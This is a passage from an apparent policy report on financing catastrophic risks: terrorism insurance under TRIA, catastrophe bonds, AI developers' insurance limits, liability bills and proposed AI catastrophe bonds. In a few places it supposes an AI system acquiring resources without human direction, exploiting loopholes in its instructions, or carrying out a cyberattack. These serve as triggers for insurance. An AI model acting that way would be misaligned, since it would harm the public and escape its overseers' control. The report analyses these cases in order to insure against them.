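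Swiss Re's index avoids some of this but carries basis risk, and somebody still has to estimate the industry's losses.

Separating the first payment from the bond could ease the trade-off. The Center for Global Development suggested that when a payout looks inevitable, the World Bank could send its own money at once and collect the bond's money later. This would have been fairly safe in early March 2020, because bid prices for Class B already implied a near-total loss about six weeks before AIR confirmed one.

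The Bank would have made a mistake if it had advanced $57 million to Congo in June 2019 because the death toll was high enough, since the bonds would never have repaid it. The Bank, a large insurer or a government could have absorbed that loss. A company close to bankruptcy could not make such an advance, so its victims would have to wait for the trigger or rely on another lender.

Lawyers at Brown Rudnick proposed dropping automatic triggers and letting investors vote on whether to give up their principal. A vote could be quick and could take account of harm that no formula anticipated. But the sponsor would need investors willing to vote to lose their own money, and it could not count on a payout when deciding how much other cover to buy.

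## Terrorism insurance: the state as the top layer

Commercial insurance policies in the United States normally covered terrorism at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, and reinsurers reimbursed roughly two-thirds of it. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their coverage.

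Building projects stalled without terrorism cover because lenders required it, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of cover also grounded aviation, though the government ordered the first grounding, on the day of the attacks, for security reasons. They fear a repeat with AI. In their worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage sets off an economic slowdown, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, and the country loses several trillion dollars of output. That figure is speculative, but 2001 showed that businesses can lose their insurance after a disaster that did them no direct damage.

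Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Private insurers sell the cover, and the federal government reimburses them for part of a very large loss. Congress meant the programme to last three years and has since extended it four times.

### How the government shares a loss

Insurers that sell the main kinds of commercial property and liability insurance must offer to cover terrorism on much the same terms as other causes of loss. The Act does not set a price, and customers may decline. Many insurers leave out nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which they may do if their policies exclude those causes generally. The main exception is workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, because state law requires it to cover terrorism of every kind.

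Federal money becomes available only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must have caused at least $5 million of losses, and whoever committed it must have been trying to coerce the American public or government. Criminals who spread destructive software purely for ransom might not meet the requirement about intent, and an AI accident would not meet it, however large the loss.

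After certification, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives these terms:

- The government pays nothing until the year's insured losses pass $200 million.
- Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
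- Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.

Policyholders would bear losses above $100 billion. Below that figure, the government must by law pay its share, a duty it does not have for large reactors under the Price-Anderson Act.

Afterwards the Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on all commercial policies in the covered lines, even those of customers who declined terrorism cover. How much it must recover depends on a retention figure for the whole industry, the three-year average of all insurers' deductibles added together. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) sets it at $58.67 billion. If L is the insured loss, I is what insurers pay themselves and R is the retention figure, the Treasury must collect

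1.4 × max(min(L, R) − I, 0).

It may also recover the rest of what it paid, but the surcharge for that part cannot exceed 3%.

### A $60 billion attack

Who pays for a $60 billion attack depends on how many insurers share the loss. Insurers earned $327.0 billion of premiums in the covered lines in 2025, so their deductibles for 2026 add up to $65.4 billion. If the loss fell on all of them in proportion to their premiums, none would reach its deductible and the government would pay nothing.

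Suppose instead that the $60 billion loss falls on a group of insurers with $100 billion of premiums, in proportion to their premiums. They pay the first $20 billion. The government pays 80% of the remaining $40 billion, or $32 billion, and the insurers pay the other $8 billion, bringing their total to $28 billion. That is $30.67 billion less than the retention figure, so the Treasury must collect 1.4 times the shortfall, or $42.9 billion.

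| Billions of dollars | Insurers' deductibles | Insurers' 20% share | Government | Treasury must collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion, spread over all insurers | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 billion, concentrated | 20 | 8 | 32 | 42.9 |
| $100 billion, spread over all insurers | 65.4 | 6.9 | 27.7 | 0 |
| $100 billion, concentrated | 20 | 16 | 64 | 31.7 |

In the concentrated $60 billion case, the government collects $10.9 billion more through the surcharge than it paid. The law requires it to finish collecting by 2029. Over three years, the surcharge would add about 4.4% to commercial premiums.

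For losses of this size, the US government acts more like a lender than an insurer, as Japan's government did after Fukushima. It supplies cash when insurers need it, and American businesses repay that money plus 40%. Taxpayers can lose money only if insured losses exceed $58.67 billion. In the concentrated $100 billion case, they would be $32.3 billion short unless the Treasury chose to collect more.

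The federal layer has also moved upwards. Since 2015 the retention figure has doubled from $29.5 billion, the loss threshold has risen from $100 million to $200 million, and the government's share has fallen from 85% to 80%. The Congressional Research Service notes that if this continues, the programme could end up sharing very little risk.

### Take-up, prices and an untested promise

Terrorism cover became common again. The share of policies that include it rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% by 2006, and was 76% in 2025. When insurers charge separately for it, the cost has averaged 2.3% to 2.8% of the policy's premium in recent years. They charge nothing extra on policies that account for about 31% of premiums.

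Less property is insured against terrorism than the number of policies suggests. Take-up of property cover, measured by the amount of property insured, fell from 75% in 2018 to 41% in 2025. Take-up of liability cover, measured the same way, rose from 68% to 77%. The U.S. Department of the Treasury cannot say why customers bought less property cover, though some may have moved to other kinds of insurer.

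As of October 2026, no Treasury Secretary had certified an attack, and the government had never paid a claim. The programme has shown that a federal promise keeps insurers selling terrorism cover. Nobody knows how quickly a Secretary would certify a disputed attack, or how businesses would react to the surcharge.

It is also hard to tell how much cover insurers would sell without the promise. Policies outside the programme brought in about $212 million in 2025, a quarter of all premiums for terrorism-only policies, so a small market exists without federal support. Reinsurers offered between $4 billion and $6 billion of terrorism capacity in 2005, and by 2023 insurers had bought $76.6 billion of cover from them for a single loss. The reinsurers' trade association says this growth depends on the federal programme. It has an interest in saying so, but Congress created the programme to give insurers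 time to develop a private solution, and after 24 years they have not developed one.

The Act expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034. In September the Senate passed its own extension to the same date by unanimous consent. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, starting in 2029, and require the Treasury to give notice of its progress towards a decision. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. On 7 December Newsroom America listed terrorism insurance among the bills due for a House vote that week.

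The Act's expiry affects insurers a year early, because a one-year policy that starts after 1 January 2027 would outlast the Act. Insurers told the Treasury that they would start excluding terrorism from such policies. Before earlier renewals of the programme, some insurers sold policies with clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if it lapsed, and it lapsed for 12 days in January 2015. A temporary backstop can thus lead insurers to withdraw the cover it was meant to preserve each time it comes up for renewal.

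### The subsidy and the incentive to take care

The government charges insurers no premium for its layer. From 2003 to 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover. Much of that money paid for risk the insurers carried themselves, since their deductibles are large.

The subsidy is probably modest as long as the Treasury collects its surcharges. If the concentrated $100 billion attack happened once in 200 years, the $32.3 billion that taxpayers would lose would average about $160 million a year, or 4% of the roughly $4 billion that insurers other than captives charged for terrorism cover in 2025. If it happened once in 50 years, the share would be 16%. Nobody knows the right frequency, and the estimate leaves out the value to insurers of getting cash immediately after an attack.

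There is little direct evidence on whether the programme makes anyone careless. Congress told the Treasury to study the availability and price of cover and the effects on insurers, but did not mention whether insured businesses take fewer precautions. Large deductibles give insurers a reason to care about what they cover. The surcharge gives them much less reason, because careful and careless customers both pay it. A landlord who gets terrorism cover free also cannot earn a discount by hiring guards.

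Moral hazard is a smaller worry here than it would be for AI, because terrorism insurance mostly pays the businesses that suffer an attack and gives the attacker nothing. A backstop for AI developers would protect the companies whose decisions affect how likely the harm is.

### Losses from invented attacks

Insurers have few past attacks from which to estimate future losses, so the Treasury makes them estimate their losses from a fictional one. Its annual data call began as a voluntary survey in 2016 and became compulsory the next year for all but the smallest insurers. Insurers mostly report their premiums and cover, but one part of the data call describes an attack, including its location, deaths, injuries and damage. Larger American insurers, foreign insurers and captives must calculate what they would owe on the policies they have in force, and how much of that they, their reinsurers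 and the government would each pay. A contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see any one company's figures.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe a scenario in which terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware against a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service.

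| Billions of dollars, rounded | Insured loss | Insurers and reinsurers pay | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger American insurers | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Foreign insurers | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Captives | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Total | 14.6 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

The Treasury would have to collect 140% of its payments, or about $6.8 billion. Property damage and injuries to workers account for about $1.6 billion of the loss. Nearly all the rest, about $12.9 billion, comes from cyber insurance claims for a week-long outage at one cloud provider.

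Captives collect 5% of the premiums in the covered lines, but in this scenario they would receive 46% of the federal money. An insurer's deductible depends on the premiums it collects, so a captive that collects little can have a small deductible even when it covers a very large loss for its owner. If a backstop for AI copied this rule, a developer could insure itself through a captive and reach the state's layer after paying very little. A deductible fixed in dollars, or tied to the amount of cover, would prevent that.

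The exercise estimates how much one attack would cost but not how likely it is, so its results alone are not enough to set a price. They also leave out liability claims, which made up an estimated 12% of the losses from the 2001 attacks. For some cyberattacks, the U.S. Treasury has used a commercial model that also estimates frequency. In one simulation, a ransomware worm spreads through a common operating system. It costs 61 insurers nothing in a once-in-50-years event, $3.3 billion in a once-in-a-century event and $49.2 billion in a once-in-a-thousand-years event. These figures depend on the model, which cannot be checked against any comparable insured loss.

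Some attacks would cause losses far above the programme's $100 billion cap. Carpenter and colleagues, who want the government to run a similar exercise for AI, cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that caused more than $240 billion of losses. If all of those losses were insured, the cap would leave at least $140 billion unpaid. In practice insurers would owe much less than the full loss, because so many policies exclude radiation. The Treasury cites an estimate of up to $625 billion for the worst nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack.

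### Terrorism bonds in Britain and France

A few investors have accepted terrorism risk through catastrophe bonds. In February 2019 Pool Re, a British mutual that reinsures terrorism risk with government support, sponsored the first such bond, for £75 million (about $100 million). Catastrophe bonds now supply £100 million of the £2.85 billion of cover that Pool Re buys from others. France's equivalent, GAREAT, sponsored a €100 million bond in 2024 as part of a €2.3 billion programme. According to Artemis, the French bond priced within the initial range, so investors did not demand more than the sponsor had expected to pay.

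Investors bought these bonds even though terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defences, which makes past attacks a poor guide to future ones. Their purchases weaken the argument that investors will never buy a risk that depends on what people decide to do.

However, the British and French bonds together total only about $250 million, or 0.2% of the $118 billion that catastrophe bonds and similar investments supply to reinsurance worldwide. Bonds provide less than 4% of Pool Re's purchased cover and just over 4% of GAREAT's. Both sponsors also insure large national markets with government backing, so their investors did not have to judge a single company's conduct, as buyers of an AI developer's bond would have to.

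## What AI developers can insure or set aside today

If an AI model caused a disaster today, its developer would have to pay from ordinary insurance, its own cash and any money investors were still willing to provide. The developer could not use an industry pool, a catastrophe bond or a federal programme designed for such a loss.

### Insurance limits and past settlements

By October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which drew on a Financial Times report. The newspaper gave conflicting figures for the amount. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of insurance that every large American reactor site must carry, and less than a tenth of the reinsured cover behind a single container ship. A few verdicts as large as one in Florida in 2025 would exhaust OpenAI's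 cover. The jury in that case awarded more than $240 million over one fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

In its October 2026 prospectus for its first public share offering, Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this is a warning rather than an estimate. Still, it is consistent with what happened when Anthropic faced a much smaller bill.

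In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for copyright infringement. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind AI, 2026). The next is due by 25 September 2027 or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first.

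Anthropic could afford the settlement because its business was growing fast and investors wanted to fund it. After a disaster, its growth might stall and investors might stay away.

### Reserves and captives

Semafor also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Such a reserve makes a company less likely to spend the cash on computing before a claim arrives. But it doesn't add to the company's assets, and managers can spend it on something else unless a contract or a regulator restricts its use.

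A developer can set money aside more formally through a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. The developer pays it premiums, an insurance regulator supervises its reserves, and it can buy reinsurance. Its cover is still limited by the money behind it. If a developer paid its captive $200 million a year, the captive would have about $1 billion after five years, but if a disaster happened in the first year, it would have only $200 million plus whatever capital the developer had put in at the start.

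In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) expects the largest AI companies to rely on captives, which are insurers they own, if other insurers keep refusing to sell them enough cover. Google and Microsoft already have captives. Smaller competitors would have to bear the risk themselves or pay very high premiums. Trout adds that a captive is a poor check on its parent's conduct because the parent controls it.

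The use of captives around AI is growing quickly, but mostly for purposes other than covering harm done by models. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes companies using captives to insure data centres against physical damage. Such a captive would pay for a fire in a data centre, but not necessarily for harm done by the models running there.

### Why a high share price is not a reserve

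Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Part of that loss may be accounting charges rather than cash spent. Investors in a private funding round before the share offering valued the company at $965 billion, according to AllMind AI. That is more than nine times the cost of a $100 billion disaster, but the valuation doesn't show that Anthropic could pay for one.

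Suppose a developer has $50 billion in cash, and its shares are worth $1 trillion. Its model then causes a disaster for which it owes $100 billion. If investors still think the business is worth $900 billion, the developer can sell new shares and pay everyone. But customers may leave, and the government may stop it from running its models. If the business is then worth only $30 billion, the developer has $80 billion to meet a $100 billion debt. Nobody will buy new shares, because the victims' claims would swallow the money. The company can pay in full only if

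cash + value of the business after the disaster ≥ damages owed.

This condition does not depend on the old share price. Victims might not get even the $80 billion quickly, because either somebody would have to buy the business or the victims would have to accept shares in it. PG&E's fire victims took half of their settlement in shares, which had some value because Californians still needed electricity and could not easily switch to another grid. An AI developer's customers, by contrast, can often switch to a competitor's model.

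Developers that belong to large, profitable companies are better able to pay for harms. Google can draw on its advertising profits, which would probably survive a disaster caused by one of its models. It also has more to lose, and so more reason to take care. But limited liability protects parent companies as well as individual shareholders, so if a separate subsidiary trained and sold the model, victims may have trouble reaching the parent's money.

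### Exclusions and silent cover

Insurers have spent the past year trying to reduce their exposure to AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the organization that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. It applies to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry.

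Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen (2026) argues that insurers in effect regulate AI when they withdraw coverage, because businesses hesitate to use what they cannot insure.

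The approval rate probably overstates how far insurers have withdrawn, since an insurer can get permission for exclusions and never use them. AIG said it had "no plans to implement them at this time", as quoted in Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter to developers, because a company that has lost its own cover has more reason to seek compensation from whoever built the model. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses), according to Sellers.

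Older policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. They had the same problem with cyberattacks until 2017, when the NotPetya malware led to claims on policies that weren't written with hackers in mind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC does sell such policies, but insurers' rush to write exclusions suggests that many of them share the concern.

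In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how 26 insurance products and exclusions treat 55 kinds of AI threat. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position | Share of the 461 combinations |
|---|---|
| Insurer claims to cover the threat | 52.7% |
| Unclear (silent) | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 19.7% |

The market is weaker than it looks. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they say a study of actual contracts would find much less cover. The new policies are also small, with AIUC offering up to $50 million and Armilla, another specialist, up to $25 million. Insurers also do not focus on the threats that cause the most incidents. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, although a companion study of 3,054 public incidents found no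 case of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat in that study.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers could probably cover the lawsuits against one developer. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to *The coverage gap*. Kalinich said they cannot price the risk of a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

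An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim for harm caused by a faulty model, has expected claims of $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, their total will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years on average. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and any fault affects all of them, expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

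The insurer therefore needs about 50 times as much capital to be equally safe. If that capital costs 5% a year, premiums must bring in $600 million to cover $100 million of expected claims, and few customers would pay that. Real customers use several different models, and a fault may harm only some of them, so the true multiple is somewhere between 1 and 50.

Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by testing AI risks against six standard conditions for insurability. Losses from a shared model fail these conditions mainly because they are not independent and a premium reflecting the worst case would be unaffordable. None of the products they examined covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one provider fails.

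The same problem makes insurers reluctant to sell a developer a large policy. An insurer may already cover hundreds of the developer's customers, some under policies that don't mention AI. A serious fault in the developer's AI would then produce claims from the developer and its customers at the same time, when the insurer could least afford another large payment.

### Who would be liable

A liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes, so even a large layer pays nothing unless a court holds the developer responsible or the developer settles.

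In October 2026 the Trump administration adopted liability as its main way of making AI companies take care. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

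None of this changed the law victims would have to rely on. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and a customer who gave the model its instructions. Courts may also reject claims for purely economic losses, as Baltimore's dockworkers found after the bridge collapse. If a model failed for a week, thousands of businesses could lose money they couldn't recover from the developer.

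For the worst harms, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would remove much of this uncertainty. It is a model bill that the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in July for legislators to adopt. A frontier developer would be strictly liable, without victims having to prove a defect, if its model caused any of the following in one event or within 12 months:

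- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that are powerful enough to cause such harm. Developers could not use the defence that the model acted on its own. Companies that only use or distribute a model would be exempt, and contracts that make them indemnify the developer would be void. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

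If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a developer with $1 billion of assets modifies a model that a much richer company released, and the modified model foreseeably causes $20 billion of harm. The richer company could have to pay at least $19 billion and would be unlikely to recover the smaller one's share. This would help the victims and give rich companies a reason to be careful about which models they release.

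But the institute's summary of the bill lists no duty to carry insurance or hold assets. Under the bill, a developer that depends on investors would owe far more than it does now, without having any additional money to pay it.

Trout thinks clear no-fault liability would help insurers, because they could study the technology instead of guessing how courts will assign blame. Trout cites workers' compensation as a precedent. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But insurers could learn from thousands of small factory accidents a year. The catastrophes in the bill are more like the wildfires for which California's utilities were liable regardless of fault. By 2018, PG&E was paying about a quarter of the policy limit for a year's cover.

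## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

No AI developer has sold a catastrophe bond, but researchers have published two designs for one. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that investors cover rare disasters, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack that cripples the power grid. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose "AI risk bonds" for the misbehaviour of models already in use. Both designs are meant to make developers more careful as well as pay victims.

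Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk, and the bonds would create demand for such measurements. Gabriel Weil is a law professor who studies liability for AI catastrophes.

### Developers as sponsors

In Reti and Weil's design, a developer sponsors the bond through a special purpose vehicle and pays the yearly coupon. Developers might do this voluntarily, since several already face lawsuits. Regulators could also make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a licence.

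The main novelty in Reti and Weil's proposal is a coupon that depends on the developer's safety practices. Investors would receive a base rate plus a surcharge that rises and falls with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of those practices. PG&E's investors, by contrast, received 7.5% a year regardless of how PG&E behaved after the sale. The index would draw on tests of dangerous capabilities by groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI safety institute, and an industry consortium or a standards authority would combine the results. Developers would have to publish risk figures and let in outside auditors so that investors could judge the risk themselves.

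An AI disaster bad enough to trigger the bond would probably also push down AI companies' shares, so investors might lose on both at once, a problem that hurricane bonds mostly avoid. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this risk by betting against technology shares. Suppose an investor with $10 million of bonds expects those shares to fall 40% in a disaster. A bet against $25 million of shares would then cover the loss of all $10 million. But if the shares rose 20% in a year without a disaster, the bet would lose $5 million, several times the coupon. Options would limit that loss, but the investor would want a higher coupon to cover their price.

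### Three triggers and an escrow

Reti and Weil describe three possible triggers and expect the market to find out which works best.

Basing a bond's payout on a court's award of damages would be the most accurate option, but it would be slow. With so few precedents, investors would also face as much risk from how courts rule as from the technology itself.

A parametric trigger would depend on a measurable event. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold without human direction. One reader of the essay asked what it means for an AI to control resources if the money is held in a fund under the name of a person who follows the AI's instructions. The developer's own logs may also be the best record of the event, which is a problem because a developer close to bankruptcy would gain from reporting it and a financially healthy one might prefer not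 to.

Parametric triggers can work for some technology failures. The Geneva Association reports that in April 2024 the reinsurer Hannover Re sponsored Cumulus Re, a private one-year bond of $13.75 million that pays according to how long major US cloud regions are out of service. A similar bond could cover an outage at a large AI provider, because anyone can observe when a service is down. It would help businesses that depend on the model, but it would pay nothing to victims of an attack by a model that stayed online.

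The third trigger is an index of losses attributed to AI across the whole industry. Nobody has to establish which developer was responsible, but somebody still has to decide which losses count. Leung and colleagues point out that one loss can look like a cyber incident, a professional error, a crime or a media claim, depending on how people describe it. If a faked video of an executive tricks an employee into sending money, the loss could count as fraud that involved AI or as an AI loss. Reti and Weil concede that an industry-wide trigger could weaken each developer's reason to be careful, since everyone shares the cost of one firm's failure. They think the index-linked surcharge would help with this problem.

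Counting harm might be easier than detecting misbehaviour. A bond could use thresholds from the Future of Life Institute's model bill, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, but a court or an expert panel would still have to decide whether a model caused the deaths.

Reti and Weil's most practical suggestion combines two triggers. When monitors detect a specified technical failure, the vehicle moves the investors' money into escrow. It pays the money out only after a court confirms that the developer is liable.

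The escrow would fix a problem with PG&E's bond by stopping investors from getting their money back while a slow lawsuit was still running. It would also prevent payouts for technical failures that harmed nobody. But victims would wait as long as with a court trigger alone, and investors would want to be paid for having their money locked up for years.

Requiring both conditions also makes the bond more likely to fail to pay out after a real disaster. Suppose the technical trigger is met in 80% of the disasters the bond is meant to cover, and courts find the developer liable in 70% of those cases. The bond then pays out in 56% of the disasters. The World Bank's pandemic bonds likewise did not pay out for the Ebola outbreak in Congo because every condition had to be met at once.

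### How much cover $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want that 2% back plus four to six times as much again:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

They think a large developer could plausibly pay about $10 million a year, since such companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Five developers would together pay $50 million a year. That would buy about $357 million of cover if the annual price is 14% of the cover, or $500 million if it is 10%, which they round to $350–500 million.

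The formula counts the expected loss twice, because the multiple already includes it under the usual definition, which the Artemis figures cited by Reti and Weil also use. With multiples of four to six, the coupon should be 8–12%, so $50 million a year would support about $417–625 million of bonds.

Reti and Weil's higher coupon may nevertheless be closer to what investors would charge. It is a multiple of five to seven under the usual definition. Artemis calculates that Beazley's three latest cyber bonds had an average multiple of 6.84, down from 10.71 for its 2024 issues. Artemis also reports that the rating agency AM Best put Chubb's latest cyber bond at 5.4 and thought investors might still be charging extra for novelty. Ordinary catastrophe bonds are much cheaper, with an average multiple of 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market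 Report* (2026).

| Price assumed for a 2% expected loss | Yearly cost, as a share of the cover | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil's formula | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| The same multiples, usual definition | 8–12% | $417–625 million |
| Average multiple of new bonds, spring 2026 | 4.6% | $1.1 billion |
| Average multiple of Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds | 21.4% | $233 million |

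The last row is probably too pessimistic. Bodoff and Gan (2021) found that multiples shrink as expected loss grows, so one bond's multiple can't be applied unadjusted to a bond with a different expected loss. Beazley's 2024 bonds had an average expected loss of only 1.15%. A better comparison is the riskiest class of its late-2025 issue, which had an expected loss of 2.05% and paid investors 10.5%. At that price, $50 million a year buys $476 million of cover, near the top of Reti and Weil's range.

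The estimate leaves out the cost of intermediaries, who took nearly $12 million a year on a $200 million bond for PG&E, or about 6% of the cover. If AI developers had to pay the same rate on top of a coupon of 8–12%, they would get only about $280–360 million of cover. Bermuda's proposed vehicle for large companies might reduce that cost.

It is also unclear whether the five developers would share a bond. Reti and Weil add up the premiums as if they would, but they also want each developer to pay for its own risk. At Reti and Weil's prices, separate bonds would give each company $71–100 million of cover. With a shared bond, one company's disaster could leave the other four without cover, and the expected loss would have to reflect all five companies' risks. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of emptying the bond, the combined chance would be 9.6% per year. Even at a low price of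 twice the expected loss, $50 million in premiums would then buy only about $260 million of cover.

All these sums are small compared with the harms in question. Even $625 million is less than half of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think regulation, more participants and growing confidence could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years. At a coupon of 10–14%, developers would pay $300–700 million a year for that much cover.

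### Where the 2% comes from

For a hurricane bond, a modelling firm normally calculates the expected loss by simulating thousands of storm seasons and working out how often losses would pass the attachment point. Artemis cautions that even this figure is only a modelled interpretation of the risk. If investors want a safer bond, the sponsor can raise the attachment point until the expected loss is low enough.

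Reti and Weil offer 2% as their own estimate, without a model or an attachment point (the level of loss at which the bond starts to pay). The figure means little without an attachment point, because a bond that pays for the first $100 million of AI harm is far riskier than one that starts paying at $10 billion.

The 2% figure resembles those of ordinary catastrophe bonds. Evans (2026) reports in *Cat bond market breadth expands, issuance concentrates in 1% to 3% EL* that new issues are concentrated at expected losses between 1% and 3%. So 2% reasonably describes the risk that investors like to buy, but it is not evidence about how often AI systems will cause disasters.

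The price depends heavily on this guess. If the true expected loss were 6%, investors earning 10–14% would still profit on average. At 15% they would lose money, and at 0.2% the developers would be paying 50 to 70 times the average payout. Nobody has the data to rule out any of these figures. Investors might not buy the bonds at all, though Reti and Weil think people would learn something about the risk even from an unsold bond.

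*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes extending the federal exercise on fictional terrorist attacks to AI disasters. The results could help a sponsor choose an attachment point but, as with terrorism, would not provide the probability needed to establish a 2% expected loss.

### A model of AI risk bonds

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini focus on current AI systems and leave aside the debate over existential risk. They want to cover "rogue" behaviour, which they define as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or materially misleading outcomes. Examples include a system that exploits a loophole in its instructions and one that keeps giving confident wrong answers where accuracy matters.

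They also try to show mathematically that the market would charge riskier developers more. An investor has one unit of money and can put it in a safe asset, which returns r, or in the bond. The bond returns R unless the trigger is met, which happens with probability p and leaves the investor with zero. For simplicity, the bond pays no yearly interest, so R includes the investor's whole reward.

The investor dislikes risk and values a final sum w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike. The safe asset is therefore worth 1 − e^(−ar) to the investor, and the bond is worth (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)), because a total loss is worth nothing. If one investment were more attractive, money would flow into it until its return fell. In equilibrium the two are equally attractive:

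(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Solving for R gives the return that the bond must offer:

R = −(1/a) ln(1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − p)).

The logarithm is defined only if p is below e^(−ar). At or above that level, no return is high enough to attract the investor, because extra money adds less and less satisfaction while a total loss remains just as bad.

With a = 1 and a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), R is about 1.078 when p is 2% and 1.267 when p is 10%. No bond can sell if p exceeds about 35%.

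The probability p depends on what investors believe about the system's impact, which is a number that can be good (positive) or bad (negative). They expect an average impact of μ, and s measures how widely the impact could vary around it. The trigger is a negative threshold τ. If the impact follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).
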